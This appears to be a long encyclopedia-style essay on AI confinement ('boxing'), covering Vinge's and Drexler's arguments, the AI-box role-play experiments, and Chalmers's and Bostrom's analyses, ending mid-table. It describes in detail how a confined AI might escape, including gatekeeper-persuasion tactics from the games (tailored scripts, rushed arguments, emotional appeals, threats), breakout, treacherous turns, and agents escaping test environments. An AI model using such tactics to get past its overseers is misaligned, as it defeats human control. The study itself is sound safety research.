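# Whether a capable AI would escape human control if it wanted to, and whether humans could simply refuse to release it

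## The claim, the reply and their first statements, 1951 to 1993

AI confinement, or boxing, means running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a few channels that people control. The simplest box is a computer with no network connection and a single text screen. A gatekeeper is a person or organization with the power to let the AI out. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for four decades over whether a box could hold a machine much more intelligent than its keepers.

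The escape claim is that any sufficiently capable AI with a motive to leave its restrictions would eventually do so. The restraint reply is that an AI stays confined unless people release it, and people can choose not to. Release means a deliberate human act that gives an AI wider access to the world. For example, a developer might connect the AI to the internet, open it to the public, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Both sides assume for the sake of argument that the AI wants to escape, leaving open whether real systems would.

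The terms of the dispute come from an exchange between two American writers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler looked for ways to handle dangerous technologies, including superhuman AI, without giving up their benefits. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, responded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He summarized Drexler's proposal as confining superhuman machines with built-in rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and use the results safely. Vinge thought this would fail because confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

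### Turing's power switch and Good's proviso

The idea of an off switch is older than either text. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". According to a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2018), Turing was making fun of people who feared the machines, just as he teased enthusiasts by remarking that another machine would best appreciate a machine's sonnets. Even as a joke, his remark about turning off the power contains the reply that people could restrain the machines, since people control the power. It also shows a weakness in that reply, since somebody must know which moments are strategic.

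I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the prospect more seriously. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

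Writers who quote the passage usually drop the condition, as Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. But his condition relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. An AI with a motive to escape its restrictions is not docile, so the condition fails in the case that the later dispute is about. Vinge, who quoted the condition in full, complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

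### Drexler's sealed laboratory

Drexler described in detail how to confine one form of nanotechnology, the assembler, a machine of molecular size that builds objects atom by atom. Some assemblers could copy themselves, and he feared what a single self-copying machine of the wrong kind might do in an unprepared world. Scientists would still need to experiment with them, so he described a laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space at its centre no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a demolition charge and a thick shell of diamond composite surround the work space. Puncturing a sensor layer sets off the charge, which heats the contents beyond the melting point of every possible substance while the diamond holds in the pressure.

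This laboratory lets information out but not dangerous objects. An engineer designs a device and tests it inside, and the public reviews its safety before restricted machines outside start to build it. Drexler says the benefit is the chance to "pause between design and release". The restraint reply depends on the same kind of pause.

The design suits a superintelligence poorly. Drexler thought containment "no great challenge" because simple self-copying machines would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He expected far more trouble from thieves, since stopping them would be "a game played against intelligent opponents", and he conceded that no fixed wall would withstand organised malice on a large scale. An AI that wanted to escape would be an intelligent opponent already inside the wall. Letting information through is harmless when the box holds a molecular machine,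 but an AI may be able to do damage with information alone. For intelligent machines, Drexler also suggested having AI systems check and balance one another, as the branches of a government do.

Drexler was much less hopeful that people could decline to build such things at all. A researcher who abstains leaves the work to others, and a country that bans the research gives up the lead, possibly to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would need a line between permitted and forbidden work, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits. Inspectors would have nothing to count, because software is intangible, and nobody could rule out a breakthrough by "some hacker in a basement". To impose a ban by force, one power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals. Drexler did think selective delay was possible, by a group of democracies far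 enough ahead to proceed with caution. He warned that they might panic if they came to fear losing the race.

These arguments concern research. Declining to release a machine that already exists is easier, because the developer knows what the machine is and only has to leave it where it is. But the next developer to build one faces the same choice, and Drexler's reasons for expecting somebody to go ahead also apply to release.

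### Vinge's locked house

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge had "little doubt" that over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. If a human mind that is merely faster can do that, a better kind of mind should find it easier.

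Much of the argument depends on the difference in speed. A year has about 8,766 hours, so if the prisoner thinks a million times faster than a human, one hour for the guards is about 114 years for the prisoner. A guard who takes a minute to read a message and think it over leaves the prisoner alone for nearly two years. A plan that takes the prisoner ten years to prepare takes a little over five minutes of the guards' time. Drexler had used the same factor to make a more hopeful argument: automated engineers working a million times faster than humans could do a million years of engineering in one year, and the leading power could use that lead to build defences.

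In the NASA text, the prisoner escapes by giving the masters advice, which is presumably what they keep the prisoner for. Vinge changed the phrase when he revised the paper for a magazine, the *Whole Earth Review*. In that version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which need not involve advice. The NASA wording poses the harder problem for Drexler's scheme, because keepers who never act on anything the machine tells them are safe from its advice but have no reason to run it. The same problem affects an oracle AI, which is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions.

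Speed helps the prisoner less than the figure of 114 years suggests, at least when escape depends on persuading a person, because that person replies at human speed. A guard who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words in an hour, or about 130 words for each of the prisoner's years. The prisoner can spend a year refining those 130 words but must still wait to learn whether they worked. Persuading a particular guard also takes knowledge of what that guard wants and fears, which the guard reveals slowly or not at all. The guard also decides how many attempts the prisoner gets. Speed helps more in searching for flaws in the box's own software, because the computer responds at machine speed and the prisoner doesn't have to wait for a human. The numbers therefore support the magazine's "way to escape" better than the original's "helpful advice."

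Vinge himself had doubts about speed. He called a fast human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a sped-up human mind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He meant this as a warning against picturing superintelligence as a quick human, but it also weakens the locked-house argument, because extra centuries may not help a prisoner who can't understand the way out. Vinge expected a fast human-level mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so guards who did nothing for a couple of months would probably outlast it, unless they restarted it.

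Vinge gave no figures for the strong kind of superhuman mind in his thought experiment, and he admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like. The argument that it would escape depends on the expectation that a much better mind will find exits its keepers have missed. That expectation is reasonable if the box has exits, and Vinge assumes in his story of the house that there is one.

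### Competition between developers

A developer could also try to build the restrictions into the machine, as Isaac Asimov did with the laws that govern his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He also thought that a ban on building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because the advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was so compelling. He expected the work to continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

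Vinge aimed the argument at built-in rules, but it also applies to physical boxes, since an AI that can only send text to a reviewer gets less done than one with a network connection. Even if no guard can be fooled, the argument works when the precaution limits what the AI can do, a rival is willing to skip it, and that rival thinks the danger tolerable. Vinge claimed too much on this last point, because a government convinced that an unrestricted machine would ruin its owner along with everyone else would gain nothing by having it first. Competition pushes strongly towards release when the competitors disagree about the danger, or when each expects the harm to fall on somebody else. Vinge did not think people could stop the process, but he wrote that they are "the initiators" and can set initial conditions that make things go better or worse.

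Both of his worries remain in current work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe the outer limits on an AI system partly in terms of affordances and permissions. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. They advise developers and users to grant only the permissions a task requires, and to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed people into granting more. They also expect growing economic and strategic pressure to extend both affordances and permissions.

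The pressure is easy to see with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps of a task by themselves. An agent without tools or access is of little use. When an agent is confined by limits on its permissions, people can loosen those limits one at a time, each for a sensible reason, without ever deciding to release it. The restraint reply is clearest when there is such a decision to make.

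### Four ways for confinement to fail

An AI's confinement can fail in any of these ways:

- Breakout: the AI leaves its permitted environment by technical means, and no human decides to release it.
- Persuasion of a gatekeeper: the AI talks someone with the power to let it out into doing so.
- Deliberate release for human reasons: people give the AI wider access for profit, advantage or principle, without any prompting from the AI.
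- Influence from inside: the AI stays in its box, and people follow its advice in the world outside.

Vinge's "helpful advice" is persuasion if it leads the masters to open the box, and influence from inside if it only leads them to do what the prisoner would have done if free. His argument from competition is about deliberate release.

The restraint reply is strongest against persuasion and deliberate release, because both require a human to act, and that human could refuse. It is weaker against breakout, where humans can only build a better box or not run the machine. It also does not help much with influence from inside, because a company could refuse every request for internet access and still carry out a plan that its AI had written.

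An AI has fully escaped when it is running where its developer can neither find it nor shut it down. An AI agent that gets from a test environment into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, has broken out but not necessarily fully escaped, because its developer may still be able to trace it and switch it off. Release can lead to full escape without any breakout, because once a developer has published a model's weights, strangers hold copies that the developer cannot take back.

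Lawmakers and officials more often use the phrase "loss of control", which covers a wider range of events. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of the phrase and found no agreement. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, uses it for cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where an AI departs from its operators' rules, which it could do without escaping.

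### What each side has to assume

The escape claim needs five premises:

1. The AI has a lasting motive to leave its restrictions, one that survives restarts and further training.
2. It has enough ability to find a way out and use it.
3. At least one channel connects it to something it can exploit, such as a person, a network or a flaw in its software.
4. People keep it running long enough to give it enough opportunities.
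5. Its guards, whether people or technical barriers, are such that it can beat them or win them over.

The word "eventually" depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that every attempt has the same nonzero chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give the AI about a 63 per cent chance of escaping, and five thousand give it more than 99 per cent.

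But guards can learn from failed attempts. If the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next, the AI has only about a 19 per cent chance of ever getting out, however long it keeps trying. When attempts are independent and none is certain to succeed, eventual escape is certain only if the sum of their chances grows without limit. That could happen if the AI improves as fast as the guards do, or if staff turnover and new software keep creating security gaps, but patience alone does not guarantee it. And if people switch the machine off for good, the fourth premise no longer holds.

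The restraint reply needs four premises:

1. The people in charge recognise the danger before they release the AI.
2. They really hold the decision, so that the AI cannot leave without them.
3. Everyone in a position to release such an AI refuses to do so.
4. They all go on refusing for as long as the danger lasts.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. One is that people can refrain, and the other, the escape claim, is about what would happen if people kept a capable and motivated AI running. Both would be true in a world where people could have switched the machine off but did not. To contradict the escape claim, a defender of restraint has to hold that people will in fact refrain, and only this stronger claim needs all four premises. The escape claim covers *any* sufficiently capable AI, so a single one that stayed in its box indefinitely while running would refute it, although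 nobody could ever be sure of having waited long enough.

Human gullibility matters to both lists because it affects whether an AI can win over its guards and whether the people in charge recognise the danger, especially if the AI is their best source of information about itself. Institutional incentives mainly affect whether every developer refuses and whether the refusals last, but they also determine how long a confined AI keeps running and how many channels it gets.

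Drexler gave reasons both for and against thinking that a refusal can last. Discussing a worldwide police regime that would suppress nanotechnology, he asked, "would people maintain perfect vigilance forever?", and he plainly doubted it. But he also observed that no one had ever launched or detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. He attributed this to institutions with enough redundancy that erratic people of limited competence can do a reliable job together. Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI in two respects, though. A warhead does not try to persuade its guards, and the state that owns it has little to gain in peacetime from setting it off.

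## The AI-box experiments: people playing the AI and the guard, 2002 onward

An AI-box experiment is a text conversation in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays the guard, who can let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002, when he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit. The game tests only one way confinement can fail, which is that the AI persuades the guard to release it.

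Yudkowsky (2002) wrote out the dispute as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list. One speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that this might hold a machine less intelligent than people, but that a more intelligent one would persuade its keepers to release it, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot imagine anything that would persuade him, and adds that he can always just say no. The second offers him a bet in which they will talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the first speaker will get $10 if he still refuses at the end.

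When a list member named Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he wanted to show people they were wrong about themselves. They kept telling him that they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them it was friendly, meaning safe for humans, and that nothing it said could convince them against their will.

Yudkowsky played the AI because no superhuman AI was available. If a person can persuade a determined guard to release the AI in one evening, a much better persuader should be able to do it too. A win for the guard is much weaker evidence that an AI could be contained, because the better persuader might have succeeded where the person failed.

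### The protocol

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players. Its main rules are:

- The players communicate only by text, and the guard must keep talking for the agreed minimum time, for which Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours.
- The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer the guard anything in the real world.
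- The guard has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the guard into typing "You are out" does not count.
- There is one guard, who has both the power and the right to release the AI. The guard may not talk to friends or make the AI address a committee.
- The AI player dictates the result of every test. If the guard demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that here it is, and the guard cannot report that it killed the patients.
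- If the guard asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.
- The guard may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more.

Wiik had asked what would stop the AI player from cheating, since agreeing to the rules could itself be a lie. Yudkowsky answered that the guard makes the final decision on what breaks the rules, and that the AI player wins only if the guard sends a message admitting to the release. An AI player could therefore win by cheating only if the guard consented, and he thought that getting this consent would itself show something.

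Yudkowsky said he had followed the protocol's rules for the AI player in both early games. The guards in those games played under looser rules than later guards did, because he had not yet thought of the protocol's rules for the guard. He wished he had thought of them sooner.

The rule that release must be voluntary narrows the test considerably, because it mostly excludes escape through helpful advice, as Vinge imagined it. A guard who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology device has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape.

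### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had held out, but both let him out. Yudkowsky said the second game lasted about four hours. The guard only had to listen for two hours, but the AI player could continue for as long as the guard was willing to stay.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger sums, with opponents betting up to $5,000 that he could not persuade them, according to *AI-box experiment*, a sceptical wiki article. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the guards who held out, wrote that he had taken the question of release seriously but had never been close to agreeing. Yudkowsky's own page about the experiment lists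 only his two wins from 2002, so someone who reads only that page could think he never lost.

Three releases in five games is 60 per cent, but five games are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If every guard had the same chance of giving in, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would be about 15 to 95 per cent. With a chance below that range, three or more releases in five games would happen less than once in forty times, as would three or fewer with a chance above it.

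Even that range overstates what the data can show, because it is valid only if the guards were a random sample. They were volunteers, and Yudkowsky chose among them. His stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. By his account, the later guards were mostly curious, and he accepted their challenges because the money tempted him. He also decided when to stop, which he did after two losses. The games therefore don't establish a 15 to 95 per cent chance of release for any identifiable group of people, and certainly not for the trained staff of an AI company.

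The games are more useful as evidence against the claim that nobody could be persuaded by a text conversation to release the AI. That claim is false if even one guard who had firmly resolved to refuse then sincerely agreed to release it. Such a case would also show that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. But the games cannot establish how often guards would fail, and they don't show how an organisation would perform, because the protocol doesn't include one. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

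### Later games

Other people took up the game, and some wrote about it at length. The largest series was Justin Corwin's, mentioned in the entry *ai boxing containment* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Corwin played the AI 26 times, without a time limit, against people he had approached himself. Many of them, but not all, let him out.

Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, wrote reports on four games he played as the AI in 2013, and he got out in one of them. The guard who released him, SoundLogic, had won all his previous games and lost $40 on this one. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the guard had to answer him and could not browse the web or chat with anyone else during the game. He researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality, wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, and made his arguments quickly so that SoundLogic could not consider them carefully. SoundLogic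 had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1 per cent, and raised that estimate to 10 per cent after hearing about his earlier play.

Readers then asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision. He answered in the comments on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that after "a fair bit of thought" he did not, though this change of mind would not have undone the release of a real AI. He described the release as a phase that Tuxedage had induced in him.

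Tuxedage also won a game as the guard that year. His opponent, Fjoelsvider, conceded after 80 minutes because Tuxedage had persuaded him to stay in the box.

Many people now wanted to play Tuxedage, and he accepted the two who offered the most money. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if they had lost. Tuxedage lost both games, as he reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Alexei, who had complained beforehand that it was not that hard to say no, gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning. He also got a rule letting the guard, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the fictional world. Alexei held out for two and a half hours, came close to losing a couple of times, and concluded that he would have lost under the usual rules.

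The other guard stayed anonymous and lasted five hours, partly by deceiving Tuxedage. The guard recognised the most dangerous move just in time and largely credited the detail in Tuxedage's earlier reports, so guards do sometimes learn from earlier attempts. Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses as AI and guard combined, one win more than his reports describe. He wrote at the end that he was not sure what this proves.

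Most players keep their conversations secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes one. A computer restart had cut off part of the log, which the two players rebuilt from memory. The guard, Tarwedge, had put the AI player's chance of winning at zero. Playing an AI that wanted to help people, pinkgothic pleaded that confinement was like sensory deprivation and would slowly damage the AI's mind. The AI then became frightened that its keepers might already have restored it from a backup, perhaps many times, and that it was repeating the same conversation without knowing.

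Tarwedge ran out of answers and let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. The agreed limit was two and a half hours, so he had already won, but he had not thought to check the clock. A neutral reviewer accepted the result as a win for the AI. Her one reservation was that the players' agreed backstory included a competent engineering team, which may have made the guard more trusting.

Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the players did not register the game in advance. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability, and came away thinking "My mind is less defensible than I thought."

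*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* is among the most useful accounts by AI players who lost. The AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a guard who behaved like a bureaucracy. Proposals were illegal, or the guard had to check with somebody and came back with another question. Yet by the end the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from mobile phones. The guard had also released nanobots the AI had designed into the atmosphere, after fictional engineers had checked them. The guard won under the protocol, but in a real laboratory the AI's influence from inside the box would have been a catastrophe.

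Another player, Double, tried to use disgust. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, Double told the guard that a program was about to send the most revolting text on the internet, line by line, and that only releasing the AI would stop it. The guard replied "Acknowledged". Double had no such program and no other plan, and eventually forfeited. The threat had force only because the protocol requires the guard to keep reading. A commenter said that a real guard would have turned away and called for the AI to be shut down.

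That makes nine games by players other than Yudkowsky, with three releases, not counting Corwin's series or the extra win in Tuxedage's tally. People are more likely to write about a surprising game than a dull one, so the fraction shouldn't be treated as a rate. A commenter on Datawitch's account, who had "predictably" won as the guard, wondered how many other such wins had gone unreported.

### The secrecy rule

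The most common complaint about the famous games is that nobody can check them. When a list member asked to see the conversations in July 2002, Yudkowsky explained why he kept them private. He expected readers to say that they would not have been convinced, and he thought this would be harder to say if they did not know what had happened to the guard. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer.

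He was right about how readers would react. The first commenter under pinkgothic's log wrote that they would never have done what Tarwedge did, though they thought somebody would. An AI player picks arguments to suit a particular guard, so a reader who is unmoved by one log has learned little about whether they would resist arguments chosen for them.

But secrecy also hides anything that would make a release worthless as evidence. The AI player might have broken the rule against bribes, or the guard might have accepted an argument that no real AI could use because it depends on the experiment being a game. For example, *AI-box experiment* lists among the possible tactics the argument that news of a release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously.

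Some readers doubted that the games had taken place. One said so in a thread titled *The AI Box Experiment* on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who posted there as Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere. He still wanted somebody to do the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it as a paper.

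A trusted reader can solve part of the problem. Tuxedage showed the log of his win to the guard from his first game, who confirmed that nobody had broken the rules. That excludes the crudest kinds of cheating, though a reader from the same small community is not a very independent check. Publishing everything could also change how people play. One of the players in the Datawitch game thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy, which is probably true. But an AI company would presumably record conversations between its guards and its AI, so the private version may be the less realistic one.

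### Whether a guard can simply refuse

The protocol lets the guard answer every argument with "no". Tuxedage told guards that they should win by default, and that any exception is a statistical anomaly. A commenter on his report remembered a series of games, probably Corwin's, in which only one guard held out. She was a fundamentalist Christian who considered AI research immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The commenter warned that this memory might be faulty, but the story fits the other reports, in which guards did better when they engaged less with the AI player.

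Two people who read Datawitch's account offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could make them release the AI. At those odds, an AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of success would expect to make money. One of the two predicted that nobody would take the bet.

Stubborn guards clearly exist, and an organisation could look for them. But the people Yudkowsky was arguing with did not plan to refuse for ever. They meant to release the AI once it had convinced them that it was safe, so they needed a guard who would listen and could be persuaded. A guard who will never release the AI is secure but cannot carry out that plan, and there is still a danger that the AI will influence people from inside the box.

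Colin Hales raised a different objection on the mailing list. He wrote that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but noted that some people would still propose a bigger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI with outside exposure and confine it afterwards. Developers have since done something close to the second. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing before anyone decides what access to give them, so they can know a great deal about their guards without having been outside. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations.

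### What the guards stood to lose

The cryptographer Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the first two results but wondered how committed the guards had been. They said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question the guard in public before the game and offer reasons to refuse. He thought the result would be much more impressive if the guard gave in after that. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to his page.

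The reports allow a rough comparison of guards with different amounts at stake, although money is a poor substitute for the fate of the world. The sums are known for eight games, Yudkowsky's five and three of Tuxedage's. All three guards who stood to lose $40 or less by releasing the AI released it, compared with one of the five who stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars. If money made no difference and the four releases fell at random among the eight games, all three low-stakes games would end in release 5 times in 70, or about 7 per cent of the time.

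This is a weak hint that guards resist better when giving in costs them something. But the expensive games also differed in other ways. Alexei had a rule changed in his favour, and the anonymous guard had studied his opponent's methods. It is also easy to find a pattern in eight games after seeing the results.

A real guard would have far more reason to refuse than a player who knows the prisoner is only a person in a chat. Datawitch answered that the game is also much harder for the AI player than the real situation would be for an AI. The AI player is not superintelligent, has only a couple of hours, and cannot escape by any technical route. An AI might also be able to offer something the guard really needs, whereas the protocol lets the AI player offer an imaginary cure for cancer.

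### Colleagues and a night to think it over

Real institutions rarely leave such a decision to one person. In July 2002 Sandberg proposed playing the game with a committee of guards, an audience, and a story that gave the guards stronger reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky said he would be interested in the results but asked Sandberg to label them as role-playing. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas the experiment could validly have shown that the AI's side had no fair chance.

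His page lists several versions with more than one guard. In one, the AI must convince a majority of a committee, or all of it. In another, any guard can release the AI alone but is authorized to do so only with the others, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret. He said he did not have time to run these himself. They would have come closer to testing whether institutions can contain an AI. A separate literature covers how well sharing a decision protects it.

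Sandberg observed on the Eclipse Phase forum that plenty of real prisoners argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because they face a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyal guards. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, could talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours, and finds the results of the games suspect for that reason.

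The comparison is good evidence that ordinary institutions can withstand ordinary persuasion. It does not refute the games, which put a lone guard in a position that prisons take care to avoid. *the ai box box* lists isolation among that guard's handicaps, along with unclear goals and being so close to failure. The comparison also does not show that a prison could hold an inmate much cleverer than its staff. Another forum member suggested that the person who talks to the AI should have no keys, like a prison therapist. Sandberg agreed that separating the roles would help, but pointed out that the AI could still get free if somebody outside followed its seemingly harmless advice.

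Having time to think may matter as much to a guard as having colleagues. One commenter on the frustrated AI player's report said he would often tell a real AI that its idea sounded plausible, and that he would sleep on it and ask some other smart people. The protocol does not allow this. The AI player can announce that a week has gone by, but the guard has not had a week to calm down, notice a flaw or talk to anyone.

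The games suggest this is a serious omission. Tuxedage relied on speed to keep SoundLogic from considering his arguments, and SoundLogic disowned the release after thinking it over. Pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great guard in real life, where he could step away, breathe and consult other people. A rule that no release takes effect until the next morning would burden a developer very little and might have reversed at least one of these results.

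A delay helps less against an AI that can try again the next day. Datawitch, playing the guard, gave in after four hours, and asked readers to imagine doing the job in eight-hour shifts every day.

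## Is escape certain in principle? Philosophical arguments and a theorem, 2010 to 2021

Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to settle the escape claim by reasoning instead of staging games. A proof that every box must fail would hold no matter how stubborn the guard was.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people first create a smarter-than-human AI in a simulated world, where it could do as it liked without acting directly on anything outside. They would watch it under many conditions and give it more access only if it turned out to be benign. He called the ideal version, in which nothing could leak out of the simulation, a "leakproof singularity".

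Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to people only if they can at least observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. If no information came out, there would be no reason to build the AI.

A small leak might be harmless, so this does not yet show that an imperfect box would fail. Chalmers argued further that the AI could persuade its keepers to release it. They will presumably have some way to give it more access, such as an internet connection, because many of its benefits depend on access. An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die if they wait. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence will escape if it communicates with people and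 wants to leave.

He thought the AI's observers would have to keep information out of the simulation as well as avoid talking to the AI. An AI that had read human texts could predict how they would react, and behave inside the simulation in whatever way would make them let it out. The observers would therefore need to withhold human writing and remove any quirk that hinted that somebody had designed the simulated world.

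The argument depends on how the guard decides. Suppose the guard follows a rule that assigns "open" or "stay shut" to every message the AI could send. The AI can get out by persuasion only if the rule assigns "open" to at least one message and the AI finds it. A guard who plans to release the AI once it seems safe deliberately allows for such messages, and an unsafe AI can send them too. If the guard will destroy the machine on Friday whatever the AI says, no message leads to release, so the AI can't persuade the guard however intelligent it is.

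Chalmers's conclusion is therefore convincing for keepers who intend to be persuaded. For others, it depends on whether people can stick to a rule of refusing under pressure from a superintelligence, which is a question about human psychology. His evidence on that point was a footnote about Yudkowsky's AI-box games.

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than people. He thought the method was not foolproof but almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body. He also argued that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide if the systems inside are conscious, and suggested leaving them in isolation or slowing the simulation down instead. Slowing it would also remove the speed advantage that the prisoner has in Vinge's thought experiment.

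A blog post about an earlier talk by Chalmers, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), contains a different objection. An intelligence that developed without any contact with people might be too alien to deal with, and would probably regard them as its jailers. If so, strict isolation could help create the motive for escape that both sides of the dispute assume.

### Oracles and the people who question them

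An oracle AI has more contact with people than Chalmers's simulated minds, since its purpose is to answer their questions. Anders Sandberg, who had proposed playing the box game with a committee, studied oracle AIs with two other philosophers at Oxford. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom 2012, *Thinking inside the box*).

One difficulty is that the people who question the oracle can carry its ideas out of the building, connect it to a network or build what it describes. The oracle could tempt, deceive or frighten them into doing so, and stronger physical confinement would not prevent this. Precautions therefore have to cover the people as well as the machine, for example by limiting their contact with it or resetting it between questions. Armstrong and colleagues thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would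 still be dangerous.

Yudkowsky had written in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system much more powerful than its makers, and without their values, is very scary "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'".

Some later designs are meant to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. In one of them, the oracle is rewarded only when a random event has hidden its answer from everybody, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. This could make an oracle much safer, but it works by changing what the AI wants, so it does not help against an AI that already wants to leave.

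Nick Bostrom gave the fullest philosophical treatment of boxing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his two classes of methods. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection tries to give it acceptable goals. Capability control includes boxing, stunting (running the AI on inferior hardware or data) and tripwires (which shut the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous).

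Bostrom considered physical leaks as well as leaks through people. An AI might send radio signals by varying the currents in its own circuits, so its keepers might put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such signals. Isolating the AI completely would give up its enormous potential benefits, but even minimal communication would leave some risk. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a human guard could not be relied on to resist a superintelligent persuader.

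Bostrom therefore treated capability control as a temporary aid. Unless people mean to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they must eventually rely on its goals, and a box does not improve those. Watching it in the box may not reveal its goals either, because an AI that wants to escape has a strong reason to behave well until it does. Bostrom called the moment when such an AI stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

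A defender of restraint can accept all this and answer that keeping the machine locked up, or switching it off, is an acceptable outcome.

### The price of each extra channel

Chalmers, Armstrong and colleagues, and Bostrom all note that every channel that makes a confined AI more useful also gives it another way to do harm.

| What people let out of the box | What they can gain | What the AI could do with it |
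|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A view of its behaviour in a simulation | Knowledge of how it behaves | Put on a show for the observers |
| A choice from a list that people wrote | Help with a decision | Choose the worst item |
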